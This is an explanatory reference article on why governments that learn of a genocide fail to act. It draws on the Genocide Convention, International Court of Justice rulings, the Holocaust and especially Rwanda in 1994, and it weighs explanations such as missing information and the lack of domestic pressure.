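# Why governments that know of a genocide fail to act against it

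## What is a bystander government, and what could it do?

A bystander government is one that learns of a genocide, or of a serious risk of one, and has some means to hinder it, but neither commits nor directs it. Most governments are in this position during any genocide, and many do little. Allied and neutral governments received reports of the murder of Europe's Jews as it happened. The United Nations had peacekeepers in Rwanda when the killing began in 1994. Warnings also came before the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary force, captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025. Historians, political scientists and former officials have offered six main explanations: governments had too little information, no one at home demanded action, leaders feared for their own soldiers, other interests came first, officials doubted that action would work, or each government waited for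 another to move.

Almost one country in five experienced mass atrocities or a serious risk of them between 2000 and 2020, according to the Standing Group on Atrocity Crimes' *The Atrocity Crimes Review* (2026), the work of British-based lawyers, parliamentarians and policy advisers. That count includes war crimes and crimes against humanity as well as genocide.

Rwanda is one of the most closely studied cases. On 6 April 1994, attackers whose identity is still disputed shot down the plane of President Juvénal Habyarimana, a member of the Hutu majority. Within hours, soldiers began killing opposition politicians and members of the Tutsi minority. A new government of Hutu extremists then spread the killing across the country through the army, local officials, the Interahamwe militia and many ordinary civilians. The killers targeted Tutsi, and also Hutu who opposed them. The killing lasted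 about 100 days, until the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mostly Tutsi rebel army, won the civil war in July. Human Rights Watch estimates at least 500,000 deaths, the UN commonly uses 800,000, and the Rwandan government counts over a million. In *Bystanders to Genocide*, the journalist Power (2001) applied the word "bystander" to the United States, which let the genocide happen.

### Perpetrators, accomplices, rescuers and bystanders

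The 1948 Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide defines genocide narrowly, as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, inflicting conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. The definition excludes political parties and social classes.

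Genocidal intent is hard to prove. In *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, found overwhelming evidence of mass killings in many parts of Bosnia, mostly of Bosnian Muslims. But it found proof of genocidal intent only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed over 7,000 Muslim men in July 1995. The judges held that a pattern of atrocities could prove genocidal intent only if it could not point to anything else.

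The International Court of Justice returned to the question on 19 November 2026 in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). Nine of the fifteen judges found that Myanmar's forces had intended to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in the "clearance operations" of 2017. According to an online guide to the judgment, *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the six dissenters did not doubt the atrocities but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also explain them. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the majority's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Experienced judges with years of evidence still split nine to six, so a foreign ministry that waits for legal certainty during a massacre will wait too long.

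The Bosnian case also provides tests for whether a state is a perpetrator or an accomplice. A state is a perpetrator if its own organs commit the genocide, or if the killers act on its instructions or under its effective control in that operation. Serbia, then the larger part of Yugoslavia, had financed the Bosnian Serbs and paid some of their officers' salaries, but the judges held by thirteen votes to two that it had not committed genocide. A state is an accomplice if it gives aid when it knows, or should know, what the killers intend. The judges held by eleven votes to four that Serbia was not an accomplice either, because no one had conclusively shown that its government knew of the commanders' decision to kill the men of Srebrenica when they made it. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented on both points and thought Serbia had done more than fail to prevent the genocide.

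A rescuer uses its means to get victims out of the killers' reach or to stop the killing. A government can be a rescuer one month and not the next, or play two roles at once. In October 1943, for example, Sweden took in more than 7,000 Jews who had fled Denmark, while still selling iron ore to Germany.

Arms sales can blur the line between a bystander and an accomplice. Suppose a state sells rifles to a neighbour, and the neighbour passes them to a militia that is destroying an ethnic group across the border. As long as the seller has no good reason to suspect where the rifles go, it is a bystander, though one with unusual leverage, since it can stop the deliveries. Once it knows both that the rifles reach the militia and what the militia intends, further shipments look like complicity. It is less clear how many middlemen there would have to be before the seller was no longer complicit. Nicaragua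 brought a simpler case, without a middleman, in 2024, when it sued Germany at the International Court of Justice over arms exports to Israel during the war in Gaza. The Court declined to order a halt to the exports, but it reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict.

### The measures, from cheap to costly

A government that learns of a genocide has more to choose from than invasion or silence. Roughly in order of what they cost the government that takes them, its options are these:

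1. Public warning. Leaders name the killers and their victims and promise prosecution. The price is some diplomatic friction.
2. Asylum. Officials issue visas, open a border or help people to reach one. This takes money and may anger voters, but it puts no soldier in danger.
3. Jamming broadcasts. If a radio station directs the killing, technicians can drown out its signal, often from an aircraft outside the country.
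4. Sanctions, such as an arms embargo, frozen bank accounts or a ban on trade. Firms at home lose business.
5. Pressure on the perpetrator's backers. A government threatens to withhold aid, weapons or favours from whoever supplies the killers, and puts its relations with that patron at risk.
6. Peacekeepers. Soldiers under a UN or regional flag guard camps, roads and hospitals, usually with the host government's consent. Some may die.
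7. Air power, to strike the killers' forces or keep their aircraft on the ground. It can draw the government into a war.
8. Ground troops, who can separate killers from victims by force, at the highest risk to the government's own people.

The order is not fixed. Granting asylum to a million people may be a greater burden on a government than imposing sanctions on a country it hardly trades with. More burdensome measures also do not always save more people, since a bombing raid may save nobody, while a visa certainly saves the person it gets out.

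A government fails to act, in the full sense, only when it refuses every measure on the list. One that sends no troops but takes in refugees, jams the radio and cuts off the killers' supplier has acted, though perhaps inadequately. Reluctance to lose soldiers may explain why a government refuses the last three measures, but not why it refuses the first five. Most bystander governments issue at least a statement, so the useful question is usually why they stopped where they did.

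### The duty to prevent

A government that takes none of these measures can also be in breach of a treaty. In Article I of the Genocide Convention, the parties undertake to prevent genocide as well as to punish it. In a 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice worked out for the first time what the duty to prevent requires of a state that is not itself committing the genocide. The judges held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached this duty at Srebrenica.

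The duty begins when a state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it, even if the state is not certain that genocide will occur. The Court found that the Bosnian Serb commanders at Srebrenica formed the intent to destroy on about 12 or 13 July 1995, and that the acts of genocide began on about 13 July. If the duty had required certainty, it would have begun only when the killing did. The Court held that Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once the decision had been made to occupy the enclave, which was earlier. A government therefore gains little in law by avoiding the word "genocide", as American officials did in 1994 for fear that it would oblige them to act.

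How much a state must do varies with its capacity to influence the killers, which depends partly on distance and on the strength of political, military and financial ties. Serbia's influence over the Bosnian Serbs was unlike that of any other party to the Convention, so the Court expected more of it than it would of a remote country with no such ties. A state must also keep within international law, so the duty does not in itself permit it to invade.

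The Court called this an obligation of conduct and not of result. A state does not have to succeed in preventing genocide, but it must use all means reasonably available to it. It breaks the duty if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have contributed to prevention, and nobody needs to prove that those measures would have worked. The Court reasoned that a state cannot defend itself by showing that its own efforts would have fallen short, because the efforts of several states together might have been enough. Doubt that action would work and the habit of waiting for others are therefore not legal excuses, though both may still explain why governments fail to act.

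The judges could not conclude that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre, so they ordered no compensation. The only remedy for Serbia's failure to prevent it was a declaration that Serbia had broken its duty. Forlati, in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, points out that the Court attached responsibility only to manifest breaches and did not spell out what the duty contains. Serbia was also not a typical bystander, since it paid some of the killers' officers. *Bystanders No More*, a study of third states under the Convention, goes further than that precedent. It traces how the duty has come to reach beyond a state's own borders, even to states with no direct stake in the conflict, though the Court has yet to find such a state in breach.

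Two later rulings widen the duty somewhat. In a preliminary judgment in the Myanmar case, the International Court of Justice (2022) held that all parties to the Convention share an interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may hold another to account. That let The Gambia, a small West African country thousands of miles from the Rohingya, continue its suit. A lawsuit demands little of a government, and even one with almost no influence can file it, although The Gambia did so two years after the killings. Trapp (2026), in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door*, notes that the case ended in the first judgment to hold a state directly responsible for committing genocide.

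On prevention, the same judgment found that Myanmar did nothing to hold back civilians who joined its forces in the attacks. Because Myanmar was also the perpetrator, on its own territory, the finding is of little help in working out what other states must do. The timing of a breach matters more to them. In 2007 the Court held that a state could be responsible for failing to prevent a genocide only if the genocide took place. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the new judgment as recognising that a state can breach the duty while there is still only a serious risk. If that reading is right, a bystander could be in breach even if no genocide follows. It might also be easier to sue. The Court normally refuses to judge the conduct of a state that is not a party to the case, but a claim that a bystander ignored a risk may not require it to decide whether an absent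 state committed genocide.

States have a political duty as well as this legal one. Under the "responsibility to protect", which UN member states adopted at their 2005 World Summit, each state must protect its own population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and other states should help it to do so. Member states also said they were prepared to act together through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means were inadequate and a state was manifestly failing to protect its people. This promise created no new legal obligation.

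### A way to compare the explanations

The six explanations are easier to test against one another when each has a definite place in a government's decision. The decision inequality below is this reference's own bookkeeping device and does not come from the literature. A government takes a measure when

q × s × w + d > r + o

Here q is the government's confidence, from 0 to 1, that genocide is under way. The measure would save s lives beyond those that others would save anyway, and the deciders give each foreign life a weight of w. The domestic reward for acting, d, is negative if voters would punish the government for it. The losses from acting are r, the expected loss of the country's own people, and o, the loss to its other interests. Every term is on the deciders' own scale, with the life of one fellow citizen as a convenient unit.

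As a hypothetical example, suppose q is 0.8, w is 0.001, and nobody at home cares either way, so d is zero. Jamming a radio station would save 10,000 people, risk no soldiers and set back other interests by 5 units. The left side is 8, which is more than 5, so the government jams the station. Sending ground troops would save 100,000 people, which raises the left side to 80, but the government would lose 100 soldiers and set back other interests by 50 units, so it keeps the troops at home. If w falls to 0.0001, the left side for jamming drops to 0.8, and the government refuses to jam the station even though doing so would put no soldiers at risk.

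| Explanation | Term | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | q is low | The government refuses although its own officials report the genocide with confidence |
| No one at home demands action | d is near zero or negative | It refuses in the face of strong public pressure to act |
| Fear of casualties | r is high | It refuses measures that risk no soldiers |
| Other interests | o is high | It refuses where no ally, trade or other priority is at stake |
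| Doubt that action would work | s is low | It refuses although its advisers expect the measure to save many |
| Waiting for someone else | s is low, because others may act | It refuses although it knows that no one else will act |

In the right-hand column, a case counts against an explanation if the proposed obstacle is absent and the government still refuses to act. Such a case shows that the obstacle is not necessary for inaction, but it may still matter in other cases, because a government can have two reasons that are each sufficient, and removing one leaves the other. The evidence that an obstacle matters is stronger when only that obstacle disappears and the government then acts.

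None of the six explanations is about w, which may be very low. It may also not be constant. Psychologists who write about "psychic numbing" claim that feeling for victims does not grow, or even shrinks, as their number rises, in which case w falls as s goes up. A low w would make every other obstacle look decisive, because even a small drawback to acting would outweigh thousands of lives.

The device can also be abused, because anyone can explain any refusal afterwards by picking values that make the right side larger. The values have to come from evidence independent of the refusal, such as intelligence reports, opinion polls and military estimates from the time.

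## Did governments know in time?

When President Bill Clinton visited Rwanda in March 1998, he told survivors that people like him, sitting in offices, had not fully appreciated the depth and speed of the killing. Other leaders have made similar excuses. If they are right, their confidence that genocide was under way (q in the decision inequality) was too low, and better reporting might have moved them. But "we did not know" can mean at least four things:

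- No report reached the government.
- Reports arrived, but officials did not believe them.
- Officials believed that many people were dying but took the deaths for those of a civil war.
- Officials suspected the truth and avoided finding out more.

A government lacks information only when no report reaches it. Officials who disbelieve or misread a report have the evidence in their files, and those who avoid finding out stay uncertain for some other reason, such as fear of having to send soldiers. Historians can often tell these cases apart from the archives. They may find nothing at all if no report arrived, a sceptical note on a cable if officials disbelieved it, a memo about "the fighting" if they misread it, or an instruction to stop sending such news if they didn't want to know.

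### The Holocaust

On 8 August 1942 Gerhart Riegner, who represented the World Jewish Congress in Geneva, asked the American and British consulates there to forward a telegram. A German industrialist had brought word to Switzerland of a plan, under discussion at Hitler's headquarters, to deport 3.5 to 4 million Jews to the East and kill them that autumn, perhaps with prussic acid. Riegner added that he could not confirm this. His news was out of date, because German units had been shooting Jews in the occupied Soviet Union since June 1941 and were already gassing them at camps in Poland.

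American diplomats thought Riegner's message was a war rumour. The State Department withheld it from Rabbi Stephen Wise, the American Jewish leader it was meant for, but Wise received it through a British member of parliament at the end of August. Sumner Welles, the Under Secretary of State, asked him to keep quiet while the department checked it. On 24 November Welles told him the message was true. The check took almost three months, during which the Germans were killing Jews faster than at any other time in the war.

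On 17 December 1942 eleven Allied governments and the French National Committee declared that Germany was carrying out Hitler's intention to exterminate the Jews of Europe. They promised to punish those responsible. After that date none of them could claim that it had not been informed. But the declaration contained no rescue plan, and the United States did not create a rescue agency, the War Refugee Board, until January 1944. In February 1943 the State Department told its legation in Bern to stop forwarding private messages like Riegner's, an instruction that is hard to explain except as avoidance.

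Disbelief could persist even after an official declaration. Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish underground, had secretly entered the Warsaw ghetto in 1942 and seen people starving there. In July 1943 he described this to Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the US Supreme Court and a friend of President Roosevelt. Frankfurter said he was unable to believe him. When the Polish ambassador protested, Frankfurter explained that he was not calling Karski a liar. The story rests on Karski's later recollection, and Frankfurter did not run a ministry, so it does little to explain why policy did not change. Because Frankfurter had good reason to care and did not doubt Karski's honesty, it has become the standard example of a report that was received but not believed.

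### Rwanda before the killing

In Rwanda, the person who most clearly lacked warning was Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the peacekeepers of the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR). The mission was to help carry out the August 1993 power-sharing agreement between the government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front. Two international commissions had already warned of a possible genocide, but according to Power, nobody at UN headquarters gave Dallaire their findings. For his first visit he had a road map, a copy of the peace agreement and an encyclopedia's summary of Rwandan history.

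By January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, had an informant named Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, who worked for the Interahamwe militia. In *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"*, Dobbs (2014) pieced together Turatsinze's story from court records and cables. Turatsinze said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. The militia also planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. Turatsinze offered to show the UN a cache of at least 135 weapons in return for protection. In a cable dated 11 January, now called the "genocide fax", Dallaire told UN headquarters in New York that he meant to act within 36 hours. UN officials forbade a raid, which they thought exceeded his mandate. They told him instead to take the allegations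 to President Habyarimana, whose own party backed the militia.

UN officials in Rwanda also told American, British and Belgian diplomats what the cable contained, but nobody shared it with the Security Council, according to Lynch (2015). This left most of the Council's members without information that some of its most powerful members had.

Not everyone who heard of the warning believed it. As Dobbs recounts, the Belgian military intelligence analyst for Rwanda regarded Turatsinze as a deserter who might want money or asylum, and in February dismissed the information about weapons as neither very reliable nor particularly usable. The French embassy found the story plausible but could not rule out a trick to discredit the president. These doubts had some basis. The international criminal tribunal for Rwanda later found that the army had armed and trained the militia, but was not convinced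 that the purpose at that stage was extermination. It also cited evidence that the lists covered only people suspected of working with the rebels. Turatsinze had also lied about receiving commando training from the army.

Like Riegner's industrialist, Turatsinze was wrong about details but right about the danger. On 7 April soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. The tribunal cautioned that later events do not prove that an informant was reliable at the time. But the UN had more than his word to go on. On 12 January Turatsinze took a peacekeeper into the ruling party's headquarters and showed him about 50 automatic rifles, and the next evening he showed peacekeepers three more stores of weapons. UN headquarters still refused a raid. Its officials had recently lost peacekeepers in Somalia, and they feared the consequences of using force more than they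 doubted the informant.

UNAMIR's daily reports, published by the National Security Archive (2014), a research institute in Washington, record attacks in February that killed dozens of Tutsi and, on 1 March, that shops had sold many machetes in the previous few days. On 25 February the Belgian foreign ministry warned its UN delegation that there could be a "new bloodbath" without a stronger UNAMIR. Three days later, according to documents gathered by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Belgian ambassador replied that the United States and Britain were thinking of withdrawing the force if it ran into difficulties.

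### What arrived in April

After the attack on the president's plane on the evening of 6 April, evidence came in fast but was contradictory. The timeline below shows both reports that pointed to organised mass killing and reports from the same days that pointed away from it. The American intelligence comes mostly from documents that Ferroggiaro (2004) used in *The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* to trace what officials in Washington received. For the Security Council, Dobbs (2014), in *Inside the UN Security Council*, published the cables that British, New Zealand, Czech and American diplomats sent home.

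| April 1994 | Towards organised mass killing | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | State Department analysts report that soldiers have killed the prime minister and other politicians | The same analysts think the fighting is limited to the capital |
| 8 | CIA analysts report that security forces killed "numerous Tutsi civilians" in Kigali | Pentagon officials see "a glimmer of hope" that the crisis is waning |
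| 11–12 | Pentagon analysts expect hundreds of thousands of deaths if the peace process fails; State Department analysts fear a "bloodbath" if the peacekeepers leave suddenly | *The New York Times* reports that the fighting has lessened |
| 16–18 | The first international report of a large massacre outside Kigali appears | Dallaire tells the BBC that most of the front is quiet; *The New York Times* still gives 20,000 dead |
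| 19–21 | Human Rights Watch warns the Security Council of genocide and estimates up to 100,000 dead; the Red Cross then speaks of perhaps hundreds of thousands | The UN Secretary-General describes the killings as mainly in Kigali |
| 23 | CIA analysts write of "the genocide" and cite relief workers who say it is spreading south | *The Washington Post* wonders why so few refugees have crossed the border |
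| 25 | Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, tells Council members of "a clear policy of genocide" | |
| 26 | CIA analysts pass on a Red Cross estimate of 100,000 to 500,000 dead, mostly Tutsi, and note that eyewitnesses support the higher figure | |

In 2000 the political scientist Alan Kuperman argued that Clinton could not have known of a nationwide genocide until about 20 April. The American intelligence reports were still secret, so he worked from what journalists, human rights groups and UN officials had said at the time, and assumed that the spies had known little more. He gave five reasons:

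1. Reporters described a civil war between two sides, which the Tutsi rebels were winning.
2. They reported that the violence was fading while it was in fact growing. Only on 18 April did a Belgian radio station point out that news had dwindled because most foreigners, including journalists, had left.
3. Early death counts were much too low, and they did not rise during the second week. By Kuperman's reckoning, the figure of 20,000 on 18 April was about a tenth of the true number.
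4. Nearly all the news came from Kigali, where about 4 per cent of Rwandans lived, so it gave no idea of the killing across the country.
5. No credible and knowledgeable observer raised the prospect of genocide until the end of the second week. Even the rebels did not use the word until 17 April.

The killers were partly responsible for these gaps. Kuperman notes that they generally avoided large massacres in front of foreigners, to hide the genocide until they had finished it. Western governments added to their own ignorance in mid-April by evacuating their citizens, which made the killings easier to hide. The United States closed its embassy on 10 April to protect its staff, not to avoid learning about the killings. It lost its own source of information on the ground, although other Western embassies stayed open for a while and shared what they learned.

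The best-known reply came from Alison Des Forges, a historian of Rwanda who worked with Human Rights Watch. In *Shame*, Des Forges (2000) accused Kuperman of playing word games. She argued that by 8 April American officials knew that extremists with an openly genocidal programme had murdered Rwanda's legitimate leaders and were claiming power. In her account, they also knew that these extremists had spread hatred of the Tutsi by radio for months and had trained and armed militias, and that Rwandans had used the state's administration to organise massacres before. Some had seen a January CIA study that predicted half a million deaths if violence broke out again. She added that a State Department briefing on 8 April showed officials knew that soldiers had been killing Tutsi for two days, in the capital and elsewhere.

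Kuperman replied, in a response printed with Des Forges's article, that this list looked damning only in hindsight. By her own figures, about 2,000 Tutsi civilians had been murdered in some three years of civil war, or roughly 50 a month. Nobody, he argued, could have inferred from that rate that 250,000 would die in the following month. He described the CIA study as a low-level paper, of a kind that rarely reaches a president, and said only one of its three scenarios involved killing on that scale. He also pointed out that Des Forges's own article in *The Washington Post* on 17 April, eleven days after the killing began, did not raise the prospect of genocide.

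### Who was right, and on which date?

Kuperman and Des Forges were partly answering different questions. Kuperman asked when the president could have been sure that a genocide was under way throughout Rwanda, while Des Forges asked when officials knew enough to see what the killers were doing and where it would lead. Documents released since their exchange support Des Forges's account of the first days of the killing in Kigali, but also Kuperman's point that no one could prove much about the rest of the country.

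On 8 April, policymakers could read in the CIA's daily intelligence summary that Rwandan security forces had killed many Tutsi civilians, so Des Forges was right that they knew who some of the killers and victims were. Her claim that they also knew about violence outside Kigali is weaker. On 7 April, State Department analysts had placed the fighting in the capital, and the National Security Archive infers from a cable of 8 April that the department still thought so. Des Forges made a more modest claim in her 1999 history of the genocide for Human Rights Watch, where she held that Belgium, the United States, France and the UN understood the gravity of the crisis within 24 hours, though they could not have predicted the final toll. She also reported that at a meeting on 8 April, senior French officers predicted 100,000 Tutsi deaths. If so, at least one government expected killing on a huge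 scale twelve days before Kuperman's date.

A document from 11 April is harder for Kuperman to explain. It is a set of talking points for a senior Pentagon official, probably for a dinner with Henry Kissinger. *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994* (Ferroggiaro, 2001) published it a year after the exchange. In it, the Pentagon's Africa analysts wrote that hundreds of thousands of people would die if the peace process failed. This was a forecast, and the analysts may have had war deaths in mind as well as massacres. But it shows that by then warnings of enormous killing went beyond one scenario in a minor CIA paper.

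A government does not need certainty to act on such a forecast. In the decision inequality, a one-in-ten chance of saving 100,000 people counts as much as the certainty of saving 10,000. The duty to prevent genocide also begins when there is a serious risk of it. Even if Kuperman is right about when officials could be sure, they had reason to start preparing at least nine days earlier.

On 17 April the available information was still as muddled as Kuperman says. Dallaire was describing a military front, and Des Forges did leave out the word "genocide". But her article was headlined "The Method in Rwanda's Madness", with a subheading that blamed politics rather than tribalism. A reader who believed the headline would have understood that someone was organising the killing, which the talk of civil war obscured.

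Kuperman's own date, about 20 April, is a fair estimate of when an attentive outsider could conclude that genocide was under way, and it should not be much later. Monique Mujawamariya, the Rwandan activist whose house the gunmen had entered, had survived, and on 21 April she wrote to Clinton that this was a campaign of genocide against the Tutsi. Clinton had received her at the White House four months earlier. The Security Council voted the same day she wrote to withdraw most of the peacekeepers. On 23 April CIA analysts used the word "genocide" without further comment in a paper for several hundred policymakers.

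It is still unclear what Clinton himself read. The CIA refused to release his daily briefs from those weeks. Ferroggiaro thinks Rwanda was very likely a regular item in them, because they covered much the same topics as the daily summary.

Power's view differs from both. She accepts that many senior officials did not grasp what was happening, but argues that they could have if they had not ignored press reports, intelligence and their own colleagues' debates. In her account, the most influential policymakers described the deaths during the first three weeks as casualties of war, and they insist that this is how they saw them. That is believable for the first week or so, because Rwanda was at war and the rebels had resumed their offensive. By the end of the third week, however, their own analysts were writing about genocide, so anyone who still saw only a civil war on 26 April did so despite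 the intelligence available to them.

There is less evidence that officials avoided finding out what was happening. Mid-level staff met daily, sometimes twice, and senior officials ordered satellite coverage in the second half of April. But officials did avoid the word "genocide". On 1 May, at a meeting of Pentagon and military staff, someone noted that a finding of genocide might commit the government to "do something". The person who raised this concern had probably already guessed what the finding would be.

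### After the doubt was gone

By 26 April the State Department had little reason to doubt what was happening in Rwanda. That day Rwanda's ambassador told the department that the population was killing spontaneously. David Rawson, the American ambassador, had just left Kigali and answered that senior Rwandan officials were ordering people to kill. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, American policy should have changed soon afterwards.

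Official language changed first, but slowly. On 30 April the Security Council condemned the killings without calling them genocide. The government carrying out the genocide held a seat on the Council, and its envoy had persuaded other non-aligned members to block the word. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, used it on 4 May. In Washington, a State Department lawyer, Joan Donoghue, concluded on 16 May that there was "little question" that genocidal acts had occurred. On 21 May Warren Christopher, the Secretary of State, allowed his officials to say that "acts of genocide" had occurred, and on 10 June he publicly called it genocide. Three weeks before the 21 May decision, officials had voiced fear that using the word would create a legal obligation, but the memo Christopher approved that day contained their own lawyers' advice that neither wording would.

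The United States mostly made appeals in these weeks. On 22 April the White House named four Rwandan commanders and called on them to end the violence. About a week later Prudence Bushnell, a senior State Department official for Africa, told Colonel Théoneste Bagosora, who was coordinating the genocide, to stop the killings. But on 5 May the Pentagon advised against jamming the radio station that was inciting the killers, saying it would be ineffective and expensive, though nobody argued that there might be no genocide.

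In the dispute over troops, the British ambassador to the UN, David Hannay, told the Council on 14 April that protecting civilians was "simply not achievable" with the means the UN had. On 25 April, the day of the briefing by Médecins Sans Frontières, he warned against promising what the Council could not deliver. His argument was the same as eleven days earlier, although the facts before him had changed greatly. After the briefing, his Czech colleague Karel Kovanda reported home that a "clear genocide" was taking place. He compared the UN's attempts to arrange a ceasefire to persuading Hitler to reach one with the Jews.

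Boutros-Ghali proposed more forceful action on 2 May. American diplomats resisted his officials' plan to send a new force into Kigali and preferred protected zones along Rwanda's borders. On 16 May the Deputy Secretary of State reported that the US was "pushing back hard" over the mandate and resources. The next day the Council imposed an arms embargo and approved a force of 5,500 with authority to help protect civilians. This was a real change of policy on paper, but few governments offered troops or equipment. On 31 May Dallaire told an American official that his force could do virtually nothing without US equipment. The full force was not in place until September, two months after the rebels ended the genocide by winning the war.

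When Clinton was asked about American relief efforts on 7 June, he said he thought they were "about all we can do at this time". He cited the troops already in Korea and Europe and possible commitments in Bosnia and Haiti, but not uncertainty about what was happening. France announced its own intervention a week later. Christopher offered to airlift 50 armoured vehicles for the French operation, and the Council authorised the operation on 22 June by ten votes to none, with five abstentions.

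Most people who have studied the record conclude that the problem was a lack of will. Ferroggiaro writes that lack of knowledge was not why the Clinton administration decided against intervention. In *Preventing the Bloodbath*, Dorn, Matloff and Matthews (1999) argue that the UN had at least the beginnings of an intelligence capability and a force on the ground, but fundamentally lacked the will to use them. An independent inquiry for the UN called the lack of resources and commitment the "overriding failure" (United Nations, *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team*, 1999). It also found weaknesses in how the UN analysed and passed on information, but did not treat them as the main cause.

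The decision inequality suggests why better information might have achieved so little. By becoming certain, a government that is already 50 per cent sure can at most double the value it puts on the lives at stake, and one that is 80 per cent sure can add only a quarter. Certainty can change the decision of a government that is close to acting. But for the earlier example of a government that gave each foreign life a weight of 0.0001, it would raise the left side for jamming from 0.8 to 1, when it needed to exceed 5. Dobbs (2014) makes a related point in *The Shroud Over Rwanda's Nightmare*, that only much stronger intelligence could have disturbed the passivity of senior decision makers.

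A good objection to judging governments by what they did after late April is that by the time they were surer of the genocide, fewer people were left to save. Kuperman estimates that about two-thirds of the Tutsi who would die were dead by the end of April, so a government that did nothing then might still have acted if it had had firm knowledge three weeks earlier. This objection has some force when applied to sending an army, but less when applied to cheap measures such as radio jamming, because on the same estimate more than 150,000 of the eventual victims were still alive. Ignorance may therefore explain part of the inaction in the first two weeks, but not what followed. A better test would be a case in which governments had precise warnings before most of the killing, as they did at El Fasher.

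## Did anyone at home demand action?

About two weeks into the Rwandan genocide, Alison Des Forges of Human Rights Watch met Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser. She asked him to consider jamming the killers' radio station and reinforcing the UN peacekeepers. Lake took notes. When she asked what she could do to make it happen, he told her to make more noise, because the phones were not ringing. Samantha Power tells the story in *A Problem from Hell* (2002), the Carnegie Council's transcript of a talk about her book of the same name.

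Lake was not complaining of too little information. Nobody who could hurt the president politically was asking him to act, and Power's explanation of American inaction turns on that fact. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Foreign victims have no vote, so they cannot reward or punish the leader who decides.
2. The costs of acting fall on people at home whom a leader can identify, such as soldiers, taxpayers and the officials who argued for it.
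3. Voters hardly ever punish a leader for standing by.
4. A leader who wants to avoid political risk therefore stands aside, unless a domestic constituency (people inside the country who will reward or punish leaders over the issue) makes inaction costly.

The point about votes is nearly self-evident, although victims sometimes have relatives or fellow believers abroad who vote. Rwanda's Tutsi had very few in the United States. The point about costs is strong for ground troops but weaker for a public warning or an aircraft to jam radio broadcasts. But officials also consider their careers. In a lecture reported by Princeton University, Power said that they "see no costs to standing by, and enormous costs to standing up".

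Voters rarely seem to punish a government for failing to act against genocide. Power wrote in her book that no American president had ever suffered politically for indifference to it. The Dutch government resigned in April 2002 after an official report on how Dutch peacekeepers had failed to protect Srebrenica, but that was almost seven years after the massacre and a month before an election that was already due.

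The argument also assumes that leaders give foreign lives little weight. A president who gave them a high weight would not need pressure from a constituency at home to act (d could be zero in the decision inequality). Power states this assumption in the Princeton lecture, where she says that the victims' lives do not weigh heavily in the political calculation. Her claim is therefore that leaders care little and that no constituency pushes them to act anyway.

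### The silence over Rwanda

Power's best evidence comes from Washington in the spring of 1994, when members of Congress were not hearing from their constituents about the genocide. On 30 April Pat Schroeder, a congresswoman from Colorado, said that some groups were terribly concerned about Rwanda's gorillas, but that "people just don't know what can be done about the people". Conservationists had spent years building support for the gorillas, and no similar organisation existed for the Tutsi. Schroeder's remark is at least as much about not knowing what would help as about indifference, though it is usually quoted as proof of the latter.

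Most of those who might have demanded action were busy or reluctant. The Congressional Black Caucus sent the White House two letters about Rwanda, according to the Carnegie Council transcript. *The Washington Post* argued in an editorial on 17 April that the United States had no recognisable national interest in taking a role, "certainly not a leading role". Human Rights Watch had excellent information and access to senior officials but, as Power points out, no mass membership to mobilise. Des Forges realised during her meeting with Lake that she spoke only for herself and her organisation.

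Officials also had a recent precedent. In late 1993, about 50,000 people died in ethnic killings in neighbouring Burundi. The United States did nothing, and nobody complained. Even officials who cared about the region expected that many Rwandans could die without much protest in America.

During the same weeks, Randall Robinson, who led the lobby group TransAfrica, was on hunger strike over Clinton's policy of sending Haitian refugees home without a hearing, and the Black Caucus was campaigning hard on the issue. Clinton changed the policy on 8 May. Haiti was no more important to most Americans than Rwanda was. The difference was that a few people with standing in Clinton's own party had made the Haitian issue unpleasant for him. The comparison is imperfect because Haitian refugees, unlike Rwandans, were heading for Florida by boat.

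Power prefers to compare Rwanda with Bosnia, where war had begun in 1992. Well-known columnists demanded intervention in Bosnia once or twice a week. Several State Department officials resigned in protest over Bosnia, but none did over Rwanda. The cabinet discussed Bosnia repeatedly, but during the Rwandan genocide it never held a meeting on Rwanda alone. Yet for more than three years this pressure produced only sanctions, aid convoys and a few small air strikes, and the killing in Bosnia continued.

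The decisive change came after the fall of Srebrenica in July 1995. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate and Clinton's likely opponent in the next election, won a veto-proof majority for a bill to lift the arms embargo on Bosnia's Muslims. Clinton complained to aides that he was "getting creamed". NATO began a serious bombing campaign at the end of August. Power calls this the first time in the twentieth century that doing nothing about genocide was politically damaging.

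Public pressure may have helped push Clinton to act in Bosnia, but Dole's bill to lift the arms embargo also made inaction dangerous. If the embargo had ended, European governments would probably have withdrawn their peacekeepers, and Clinton had promised American troops to help get them out. He could therefore have had to send soldiers to Bosnia for a withdrawal even if he had chosen not to intervene. Since the bill added this danger as well as embarrassing the president and raising the reward for acting, we can't tell from Bosnia how much public pressure achieved alone.

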